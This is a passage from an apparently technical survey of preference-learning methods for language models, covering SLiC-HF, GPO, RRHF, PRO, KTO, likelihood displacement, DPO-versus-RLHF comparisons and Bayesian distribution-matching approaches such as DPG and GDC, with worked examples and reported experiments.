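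"SLiC-HF: Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback" tested two versions of its method on summaries of Reddit posts. The direct version trains on stored human comparisons. The second version samples new summaries from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model and forms pairs with a ranking model that was itself trained on human comparisons. The same ranking model, used as the automatic judge, rated the SFT model's summaries above human-written ones 45.0% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the direct version and 86.2% for the version with new samples. The last figure is probably too high, since the judge also formed that version's training pairs. In the direct version, summaries kept getting longer during training, so the researchers had to pick a good checkpoint. They suspected that the stored summaries, which came from other models, were too unlike their own model's output.

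Human raters preferred summaries from the version of SLiC-HF with sampled pairs to those from an earlier PPO model by 66% to 34%, although the PPO policy had about eight times as many parameters. But the SLiC-HF summaries were 12% longer, and the two methods did about equally well once Zhao and colleagues controlled for length.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) groups these losses into one family, GPO. Each loss applies a convex function f, with a negative slope at zero, to the gap in implicit rewards, z = β · h. The table shows −f′(z), which measures how strongly each loss acts to widen the gap. A negative value means that a training step narrows the gap.

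| Method | f(z) | At z = 0 | At z = 2 | At z = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−z)) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| SLiC, in GPO form | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | 2 | −2 | −8 |

The IPO row matches the earlier formula up to a constant factor if β = 2τ. The SLiC row differs from the original SLiC loss, which has no reference model in the hinge and adds the SFT term.

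Raheja and Pochhi define ΨPO as a convex function of the gap in implicit rewards and credit it to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, but this is the definition of the GPO family. In the original ΨPO, the function acts on preference probabilities, and the KL penalty is a separate term. IPO therefore corresponds to the identity function in ΨPO and to the squared loss in GPO.

Tang and colleagues compared losses from this family on summarisation, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model to judge the summaries. For every loss, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Peak quality was about the same across losses and came at similar KL divergences, but the best β was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most of the others. On this task, tuning β and stopping at the right time mattered more than the choice of loss, which suggests that near-certain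 preferences are a manageable problem for DPO in practice.

Their analysis also shows that all these losses restrain the policy only through the responses in the stored pairs, whereas the KL penalty in an RL stage applies to whatever the policy currently generates. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the related point that IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far each probability moves from its value under the reference model.

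### Rankings of several responses

A labeller who ranks several responses provides more information than one who compares two. Whether a method uses this extra information depends on its loss as well as its data.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, collect several responses to each prompt from any mixture of models and people, and a reward model or human labellers put them in order. The policy scores response i by its average log-probability per token, pᵢ. The ranking loss adds up

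max(0, pᵢ − pⱼ)

over every pair in which response i ranks below response j, and a second term trains the policy to reproduce the best response. The data is a list, but the ranking loss is pairwise. It reaches zero as soon as the order is right, however small the gaps.

When Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on a 7-billion-parameter model, human judges preferred it to PPO in 27 comparisons, preferred PPO in 25 and called 48 a tie. The average reward of the trained model's responses was close to that of the best response in each set of samples, so the researchers describe RRHF as learning to imitate best-of-n sampling.

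Preference ranking optimisation (PRO) has a truly listwise loss. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, number the responses from best to worst and use

−Σₖ log(exp(pₖ) / Σ_{i ≥ k} exp(pᵢ)), for k from 1 to n − 1,

again with an SFT term on the best response. The loss treats a ranking as a series of choices. If C, B and A have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of choosing C from all three is 0.67 and the chance of then choosing B over A is 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.49. This is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to lists. It treats a ranking of nine responses as eight successive choices, where a pairwise loss would have 36 overlapping comparisons. The DPO derivation works with this model too, since Z(x) cancels from every fraction.

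Song and colleagues trained on a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues and scored the results with a reward model they had not used in training.

| Training data | DPO | PRO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pairs | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| Pairs plus a response from Alpaca | 59.3 | 58.7 |
| Pairs plus a response from ChatGPT | 64.1 | 68.0 |

PRO's lead in the first row may come from its SFT term, its averaging over tokens or its lack of a reference model. It cannot come from the listwise form, because with two responses PRO's ranking term is an ordinary pairwise logistic loss. With three responses, each method led once. Adding ChatGPT's responses raised DPO's score by 11 points, far more than any difference between the two methods, so the quality of the responses probably mattered more than the form of the loss.

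Ranked lists have a clearer advantage over pairwise labels when groups of labellers disagree, because pairwise labels cannot separate the groups. Raheja and Pochhi report that identifying the groups requires rankings of at least three responses.

### Good and bad labels without pairs

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single responses, each labelled good or bad, and doesn't need comparisons between them. The label can be a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

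Let u = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). The loss is

- λ_D · (1 − σ(β(u − z₀))) for a good response;
- λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − u))) for a bad one.

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average of u over the policy's own responses. A good response therefore counts as a gain only if its probability has increased more than that of the policy's typical response. The two weights let a developer compensate for having many more labels of one kind.

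KTO also gives badly misranked examples less weight than DPO does. With β = 1 and both weights at 1, the slope of KTO's loss is 0.25 at the reference point and falls to 0.10 at a distance of 2 on either side. DPO's weight keeps growing as a pair becomes more wrong, reaching 0.88 at a gap of −2. KTO's lower weight helps if such examples are mostly mislabelled, but it slows learning if they are hard and correctly labelled.

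To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split n preference pairs into 2n separate examples, labelling each winner good and each loser bad. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from about 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and could still match it with up to 90% of the good examples removed. This is surprising because splitting the pairs discards information, and the winner of a pair may still be a poor answer. At the smaller sizes, matching DPO is weak evidence for KTO, because in the same paper's comparison of earlier methods, preference training added almost nothing to SFT for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

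| Method | Data for one prompt | Form of the preference loss | Reference model? | SFT term? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Winner and loser | Pairwise, logistic | Yes | No |
| IPO | Winner and loser | Pairwise, squared | Yes | No |
| SLiC-HF | Winner and loser | Pairwise, hinge | No | Yes |
| RRHF | Ranked list | Sum over pairs, hinge | No | Yes |
| PRO | Ranked list | Listwise | No | Yes |
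| KTO | One response, good or bad | Unpaired | Yes | No |

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both responses become less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred responses' log-probability during successful training.

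In the earlier example with three responses, training on a pair in which C beats B could move the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. The loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.20 because B loses a much larger share of its probability than C does. But C would become less likely than before, and A, the worst response, would account for most of the policy's answers. The expected reward would halve, from 0.70 to 0.35.

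C's probability could not fall if each response had its own adjustable score. A small step on the pair would raise C's score and lower B's by the same amount, so C's probability would always rise. But in a language model, responses share weights, so a change that affects one also affects similar responses.

A toy model with one-word answers illustrates the mechanism. Let a single number represent how negative each word is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". A word's score is this number multiplied by the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. A step of size 1 changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +1. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but the model also becomes more likely to say "Yes".

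Razin and colleagues observed this displacement in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with "No" as the winner and "Never" as the loser. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Displacement also occurred with IPO. It can be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it shifted to variants of the same word, such as one with a space in front.

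In their larger experiment, they tried to make chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses per prompt, and refusals ranked above other answers. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so the two texts in each of those pairs were similar. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training aimed only to increase refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness does not explain the result.

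One remedy is to add an SFT term on the preferred response. SLiC-HF, RRHF and PRO had already included such a term, though SLiC-HF's version can train on a response other than the preferred one. In the refusal experiment, adding this term prevented the drop.

Razin and colleagues filtered the data using a score for each pair of responses. They summed the model's internal representations over each response's tokens, took the inner product of the winner's and loser's sums, and subtracted the squared length of the winner's sum. Pairs with higher scores caused more displacement, whereas the number of edits separating the two texts predicted it poorly. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after an adjustment for response length, raised refusal rates by more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the problem returned. A developer who had already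 paid for human labels would discard most of them, so it would be cheaper to compute the scores before labelling.

Later work examines where the pairs come from. Han and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of how the distribution of training responses affects DPO's updates, including displacement. Raheja and Pochhi attribute displacement to the limitations of offline data, but that can only be part of the explanation, because displacement also occurred in the refusal experiment, where the starting model had generated the pairs itself. Sampling from one model may make the problem worse, since its responses to a prompt are often alike. In the same experiment, DPO caused no displacement when it was trained on human-labeled responses from a varied set of models.

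## Does direct training reach the same result as RLHF?

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective, which suggests that the two methods lead to the same policy. They do in the three-response example, given unlimited preference pairs.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a general version of this equivalence. Every policy has an implicit reward, so a policy and a reward model both represent a reward function. If both can express the same functions, the same function fits the preference data best in either form, and the RL stage only has to convert it into a policy. The responses the policy generates during that stage add no new human judgements. Yet when Swamy and colleagues compared the two approaches on language models, training on fresh responses usually worked better, so at least one of the proof's assumptions must fail in practice.

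The claim that DPO finds the policy RLHF aims for has five premises:

- Human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The language model can represent the optimal policy.
- The data cover the responses that matter.
- Training learns a reward as well through the policy as through a separate reward model.
- Optimisation reaches the optimum.

### Preferences that no reward explains

RLHF and DPO both usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, so they tend to fail together when that assumption is false. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time, and the dataset contains each pair equally often. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so both methods leave the reference model unchanged and learn nothing about the preferences.

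As an alternative, Swamy and colleagues suggest models that predict the winner of each pair without assuming a consistent order.

### What each model can represent

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyse what happens when a model is too limited to represent its target. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

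| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Which method does better? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Neither, since both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or a tie |
| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No | It depends on the case |

A small change to the example shows how a limited policy can worsen DPO's results. The reference probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the rewards of A, B and C are now 0, −1 and 4. In this version, the policy cannot distinguish B from C, so training has to multiply their probabilities by the same factor.

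RLHF still learns the three rewards separately. Weighted by their reference probabilities, the rewards of B and C average one point more than A's, so at β = 1 RLHF raises their combined share from 0.50 to 0.73. DPO uses only which response wins. B beats A in 27% of pairs and C beats A in 98%. Their weighted average is 55%, so DPO raises the combined share only to 0.55. The objective is 0.62 for RLHF's policy, 0.55 for DPO's and 0.50 for the reference model. DPO does worse because a win rate cannot exceed 100%, so C's large lead in reward raises the average win rate little more than a smaller lead would.

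Sampling new pairs from the policy would not help, because B and C would still appear in a ratio of three to two. Shi and colleagues prove that such cases exist even when online DPO, the version that trains on new pairs, uses a sampling scheme designed to speed it up.

If only the reward model is limited, RLHF optimises the wrong target, while DPO can still find the optimum. This is a realistic concern because InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy. If both models are limited but can express the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can do better than both. However, that analysis gives online DPO true preference labels for its new pairs, which are human data that the other two methods lack.

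### Responses missing from the data

Suppose the reference model now produces A with probability 0.5, B with 0.499 and C with 0.001. If a developer samples 100 pairs, C has an 82% chance of appearing in none of them.

Suppose C is missing from the preference data and B beats A 73% of the time. At β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when B is 2.7 times as likely as A, whatever the probability of C. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.27, 0.73 and 0.001 therefore has the same loss as one that gives them about 0.027, 0.073 and 0.90.

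RLHF's reward model was not trained on C either, and may score it too high. But even if it scored C three points above A, the optimal policy would produce C only about 1% of the time. To raise that to 90%, the reward model would have to score C almost 10 points above A. Developers often clip or normalise rewards, which makes such a large error less likely.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about this difference in *The Importance of Online Data*. They measure coverage by the largest value of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over all prompts and responses, where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model that generates the training data. Global coverage requires this ratio to stay below a constant C_glo for every policy. Local coverage requires it to stay below a constant C_loc only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

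Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. Song and colleagues prove that DPO's objective falls short of the optimum by at most about C_glo · √ε, and RLHF's by at most about C_loc · √ε. The RLHF bound requires the learned rewards to stay between −R′ and R′, which keeps the policy's divergence below 2R′/β, so coverage matters only within that distance. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit. Without global coverage, a policy's implicit reward can be just as accurate on the reference model's responses while its objective is minus infinity.

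This last result describes what DPO's loss permits, and training may produce something different. But because responses share weights, training on A and B can also change C's probability. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports the problem in a small test with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised one response's probability from 0.11 to 0.23, although that response was missing from the data. The reward model in this test also overrated missing responses, but PPO with a KL penalty still learned the optimal policy.

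The constants in the theorem are also hard to use. There are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so at least one must have a reference probability of 10^−470 or less. C_glo is therefore at least 10^470, which makes the limit on DPO's error too loose to be useful. C_loc can also be very large, because a small divergence still allows a large ratio for a rare response. The theorem shows that RLHF has the better worst-case guarantee, but it does not give the size of the gap in a real model.

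Raheja and Pochhi attribute this result to online methods' ability to explore good responses that the data missed. In the proof, though, RLHF's advantage comes from the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate. Raheja and Pochhi also define partial coverage as covering only the optimal policy, a condition that Song and colleagues conjecture is too weak for RLHF.

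If keeping the model close to the reference model is what matters, DPO should improve with a KL penalty on responses the model generates during training, even if no reward model scores them. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds such a penalty to the DPO loss. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same preference data for DPO and HyPO.

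| Model | Method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did and had higher win rates. Its win rates were still below those reported for PPO in an earlier study with a similar set-up, so poor control of divergence probably explains only part of DPO's disadvantage.

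### Learning a reward through the policy

A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas a policy has to choose each token according to the rewards of everything that could follow. Suppose people care only whether a response ends with a correct citation. A reward model can learn to check the citation, but the optimal policy has to favour each opening in proportion to how likely the reference model is to reach a correct citation from it.

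Shi and colleagues show that DPO can need more data than training a reward model, even if the policy and the reward model can both represent their targets. In their example, responses have two tokens, and only k of d features affect the reward of the first token. With n preference pairs, a reward model can reach a squared error of about k · log(d) / n. DPO's error is at least about d / n, because the policy's target mixes the reward with the reference model's behaviour and may depend on all d features.

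The advantage may be modest in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features were enough. With 4,096 features, the two formulas then differ by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.9, ignoring constants. The better rate also needs an estimator that searches for the best small set of features, which takes a lot of computation. They give an estimator that needs less computation, but its guarantee is no better than DPO's rate at the sample sizes for which they prove DPO's lower bound.

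In an experiment with GPT-2-large, both kinds of reward were trained on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs about safety or overall quality. The separate reward model outperformed the other as the data became scarcer. This supports the general claim about sample efficiency, although reward models are ordinarily trained with neither of the estimators in the theorem.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the two kinds of reward also generalise differently to new responses. They trained ordinary (explicit) reward models and models that used DPO's implicit reward from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with the same data and loss. The table gives the share of new pairs that each ranked correctly.

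| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New maths pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did much better than the implicit ones when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. In a more controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed, then reworded the responses. The explicit models ranked all the reworded pairs correctly, while the implicit models ranked about 2% correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing.

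The cause seems to be the same as for likelihood displacement. Raising an explicit reward for one response also raises it for others with similar internal representations, even if their wording differs. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and making one token more likely makes others less likely, which may include its synonyms. In a simplified case with fixed representations and one-token responses, each training pair changes the output weights only for its own two tokens. The implicit model therefore cannot learn to rank two tokens absent from the training pairs, whereas an explicit model can.

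Implicit models did better when the training data was chat and the test was maths or code, scoring 72.0% against 62.1% for explicit models. Razin and colleagues do not explain why. Their results contradict the premise that the two kinds of reward are equally easy to learn, but do not show that explicit rewards are always better. The tests also measured how well a model ranks responses, which can differ from how well it writes them.

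### When checking is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues designed their experiments to isolate the effect of fresh responses. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both offline and online training. The offline version trained on human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

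The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline version's, with GPT-4o as the judge. The gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the preference data, and a second pass over the offline data did not close it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely improved the results, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make optimisation easier.

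The source of the responses may explain part of the gap. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models. When Swamy and colleagues replaced them with pairs from the SFT model, labelled by GPT-4o, online DPO from the SFT model did about as well as offline DPO. But training the offline model further with online DPO still improved it, without any new preference labels.

Their preferred explanation is a generation–verification gap, meaning that recognising a good response is easier than producing one. A reward model can then learn a simple rule from limited data, and the RL stage searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas offline DPO has to search all policies. In support, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy worked almost as well for best-of-n sampling as ones of equal size.

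They also tested the explanation on two tasks where they expected little or no gap. Online training gained at most about one point when summaries had only two words, and nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but each has another possible explanation. In the two-word experiment, the labels also came from GPT-4o instead of people. In the ROUGE-L experiment, online training may have failed because the learned reward was poor, since a reward model that has not seen the human summary cannot measure overlap with it.

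Swamy and colleagues use the gap between checking an answer and generating one to explain why implicit rewards rank held-out pairs less accurately than explicit ones. Razin and colleagues challenge this part of their explanation with a test on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but computer scientists know no efficient general way to find one. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, the implicit model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%, although the implicit model could not generate a single valid route.

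They also prove that ranking correct answers above incorrect ones by a reward margin of δ need not multiply the probability of a correct answer by more than exp(δ/β). At δ/β = 3, that factor is about 20. A correct answer that starts with a probability of one in a billion could therefore get a clearly higher reward than incorrect ones and still appear only about once in 50 million samples.

This makes the generation–verification gap a less convincing explanation for poor ranking, but the gap could still affect what policies write. A policy can have low DPO loss and still be unable to produce good responses. Razin and colleagues accept that the gap may contribute to differences between policies trained with DPO and RLHF, and suggest that reliance on particular tokens may be another cause.

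### Stopping before the optimum

Real training runs do not reach the exact optimum. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward. For example, likelihood displacement can lower both the loss and the expected reward.

Online sampling can bring direct training closer to RLHF. Shi and colleagues prove that, with suitable sampling, an online DPO step approximately follows the RLHF objective, but that the error can grow when rewards are large or the policy fits them badly. In their GPT-2 experiments, RLHF gained a clear advantage over online DPO as they increased the scale of the rewards from 0.4 to 4.

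Xu and colleagues found that PPO's results depended on large batches, normalised advantages and gradual updates to the reference model. A comparison with a poorly tuned PPO run can therefore make DPO look better than it is.

### Head-to-head experiments

Xu and colleagues wanted to know why DPO led many academic benchmarks while ChatGPT used PPO. After they improved PPO's training setup, it beat DPO in all their experiments on dialogue and code generation. However, PPO trained on responses the model generated during training, while standard DPO used stored ones, so the methods differed in both algorithm and data source. They also found that DPO improved when its preference data was closer to what the model itself would write.

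According to Shi and colleagues, a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues found that RLHF with a good reward model could beat DPO on Tulu 2 models. Shi and colleagues also suggest that DPO beat PPO in one of Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments because the reward model was weak. These findings are consistent with the theory, but Shi and colleagues selected and interpreted them after the fact.

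Lanchantin and colleagues separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the data source more cleanly. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All methods used the same rewards, which came from an automatic answer checker for maths and an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model for general instructions. Offline DPO trained on responses from the starting model. Every few training steps, semi-online DPO updated the model that generated responses, while online DPO and GRPO updated it at every step.

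| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The first three columns show accuracy on maths problems. The last two show scores for following general instructions, judged by GPT-4 and GPT-4o respectively. On each benchmark, offline DPO improved on the starting model by 44% to 56% as much as online DPO did. Online DPO and GRPO differed much less on maths, and each scored higher on one of the instruction benchmarks. How recently the model had generated its training data therefore mattered more than the choice between the DPO and GRPO losses.

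On maths, updating the model that generates the responses every 100 steps worked about as well as updating it every step. On general instructions, the same interval made training unstable. However, there were only 1,000 prompts and a pass through them took about 32 steps, so each prompt would have come up about three times between updates.

In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, the online methods received more information than offline DPO, so the comparison does not directly test the equivalence claim. The answer checker and reward model scored new responses throughout training, whereas offline DPO learned only from scores for the starting model's responses. In Swamy and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the offline method, so it could not add human judgements. Lanchantin and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence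 about how to use a reward source that can score any response than about how to use a fixed set of human labels.

In their 2026 experiments, Shi and colleagues kept the starting model and prompts the same and varied what the policy and reward model could learn. They used GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) and treated another model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer.

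RLHF beat online DPO when it had the true reward and the policy was limited, but online DPO did better when the reward model was limited, whether or not the policy was too. In this comparison, online DPO learns from true preferences over its new responses, so a limited reward model hurts only RLHF. If a developer used that reward model to label the pairs for online DPO, the model's errors would affect DPO too.

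## Treating the aligned model as a Bayesian posterior

RLHF and DPO both aim for the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, but they differ in how close they get to it. That optimum is also the posterior from a Bayesian update, and several methods use this interpretation to train the language model to match the posterior directly.

### The starting model as the prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which responses are good, so the optimal policy is the posterior.

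In the three-response example at β = 1, a hypothetical judge approves each response with probability proportional to exp(r / β), scaled so that C is always approved. Bayes' rule multiplies each response's prior probability by its chance of approval and rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Response | Prior | Chance of approval | Product | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
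| B | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The last column is the RLHF optimum described earlier, the mix of responses a developer would get by sampling from the starting model and keeping only those the judge approves.

In this reading, β sets the strength of the evidence. Halving β is equivalent to applying the update twice with the same judge. As β approaches zero, the same evidence is counted more and more times, and the probability that the policy answers C approaches one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward, because an objective with only the reward penalises any probability on a second-best response.

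RLHF is then a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the closest member. Here the family is the set of policies the language model can represent. The proof of the optimum showed that the objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π_opt), so maximizing the objective minimizes the policy's KL divergence from π_opt.

The Bayesian reading separates the choice of target from the choice of how to approximate it. The exponential of the reward is only one way to define a target. If a system must never curse, a developer can give every response with a curse a probability of zero and rescale the rest. The separation also helps to diagnose failures. If the reward model overrates C, the target is wrong, and better training only brings the policy closer to the wrong target. Likelihood displacement is a failure to approximate a target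 that may be good. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) classifies methods by the same two choices.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley go further and argue that reinforcement learning (RL) is the wrong framework for this problem. They say that maximising reward without a divergence term leads to collapse, and that minimising a divergence works well without RL. This is a good argument about objectives but a weaker one about training, because their example of success without RL samples responses, scores them and updates the policy on the scores.

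They also acknowledge that the Bayesian view helps little in choosing settings such as β. It does not explain why, in one set of RLHF experiments, expected reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

### A posterior over responses is not a posterior over rewards

The posterior in the table describes how often the policy should give each response. C's share of 0.53 means the policy should give C 53% of the time, not that C has a 53% chance of being the best answer. The rewards are fixed at 0, 1 and 2, so the posterior does not describe uncertainty about them.

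The difference matters when preference data is scarce. If one reward model is trained on 600 comparisons and another on 300,000, but both give the same scores, they define the same target posterior. A posterior over rewards would normally be much wider with only 600 comparisons, and some reward models do learn such a distribution. Calling RLHF Bayesian inference does not add this information about uncertainty, so it does not protect against overoptimisation.

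### Matching the target distribution

RLHF minimises the reverse KL divergence from the target π_opt, KL(π ‖ π_opt), which averages over the policy's responses. Distribution matching usually minimises the forward divergence, KL(π_opt ‖ π), which averages over the target's responses. Both are zero when the policy equals the target, but minimising them can produce different policies when the policy can't match the target.

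The earlier example of a limited policy shows how large the difference can be. A, B and C had rewards of 0, −1 and 4, and the policy had to keep B and C in a ratio of three to two. RLHF gave B and C a combined share of 0.73. Minimizing the forward divergence gives them 0.96, because the target answers C 95% of the time and the divergence is large for a policy that seldom answers C. But three in five of the B and C answers are B, the worst response. This policy scores 0.44 on the RLHF objective, less than the reference model's 0.50.

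Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, introduced distributional policy gradients (DPG) to minimise the forward divergence. Nobody can sample directly from the target, so DPG samples from the policy and corrects for the mismatch. Let P(y) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) be the target before rescaling. DPG changes the weights in the direction

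(P(y) / π(y | x)) · ∇ log π(y | x),

averaged over responses sampled from the policy. This is the REINFORCE update with P/π in place of the reward. DPG does not maximise the average of P/π, though. That average is Z for every policy that can produce all the responses.

In early tests, Parshakova and colleagues had trouble getting this version to converge. They switched to sampling from a frozen copy of the policy, which they replaced only when the policy in training predicted validation data better. On binary strings of length 30 that had to contain a fixed pattern, the policy's cross-entropy came within about 1% of that of a model trained on samples from the target itself.

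Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, applied the idea to GPT-2. Their method, generation with distributional control (GDC), lets a developer set requirements for the whole distribution, for example that every text is about sport and half of them mention a female character. Among the distributions that meet the requirements, GDC targets the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. It has the form

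P(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …),

where each φ measures a feature of the text and each λ is a weight that the method has to find.

If the only requirement in the three-response example is that C makes up half of all answers, the right weight is log 4, or 1.39. The target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.31, 0.19 and 0.50. Ordinary RLHF with β = 1 and a reward of 1.39 for C would have the same optimum. GDC adds a way to calculate the weight from the 50% requirement, by reweighting samples from the original model.

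### Why the gradient is noisy

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so P/π is exp(r / β). At β = 1 the three responses have weights of 1, 2.72 and 7.39. All three weights are positive, so DPG raises the probability of any response it samples, including A. Averaged over many samples, the update still moves the policy towards the target, because C rises most and the probabilities have to sum to one. But a small batch without C moves the policy towards A and B.

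Rare features make this much worse. One of GDC's test tasks was to make GPT-2 use the word "WikiLeaks" in every text, which it does about once in 100,000 samples. A batch of 2,048 has a 2% chance of containing even one example. Samples without the word have a weight of zero, so early training consists of long stretches with no signal and an occasional very large step.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* by subtracting a baseline, a technique from reinforcement learning. The average of P/π is Z, so the weight becomes P/π − Z. In the example, Z is 2.79 and the weights become −1.79, −0.08 and 4.60, so the update now lowers the probability of A. The baseline also helps at the end of training. Once the policy matches the target, P/π equals Z for every response, so every update is exactly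 zero, whereas without the baseline each sample would still change the policy.

They tested the change on a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. When the task was to include the word "amazing", GDC with a baseline and batches of 256 needed about a million samples before half the texts contained the word. Without the baseline, GDC never reached half at this batch size. REINFORCE satisfied the requirements quickly, but its texts became much less varied. These tasks were far simpler than satisfying human preferences.

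### BRAIn and its two sets of weights

In *BRAIN*, Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) argue that noisy gradients have limited the use of distribution matching in RLHF. Their method, Bayesian reward-conditioned amortised inference (BRAIn), changes both the weights and the baseline.

It begins with the judge from the table. Let G = 1 mean that a response is good. The target is the reward-conditioned posterior,

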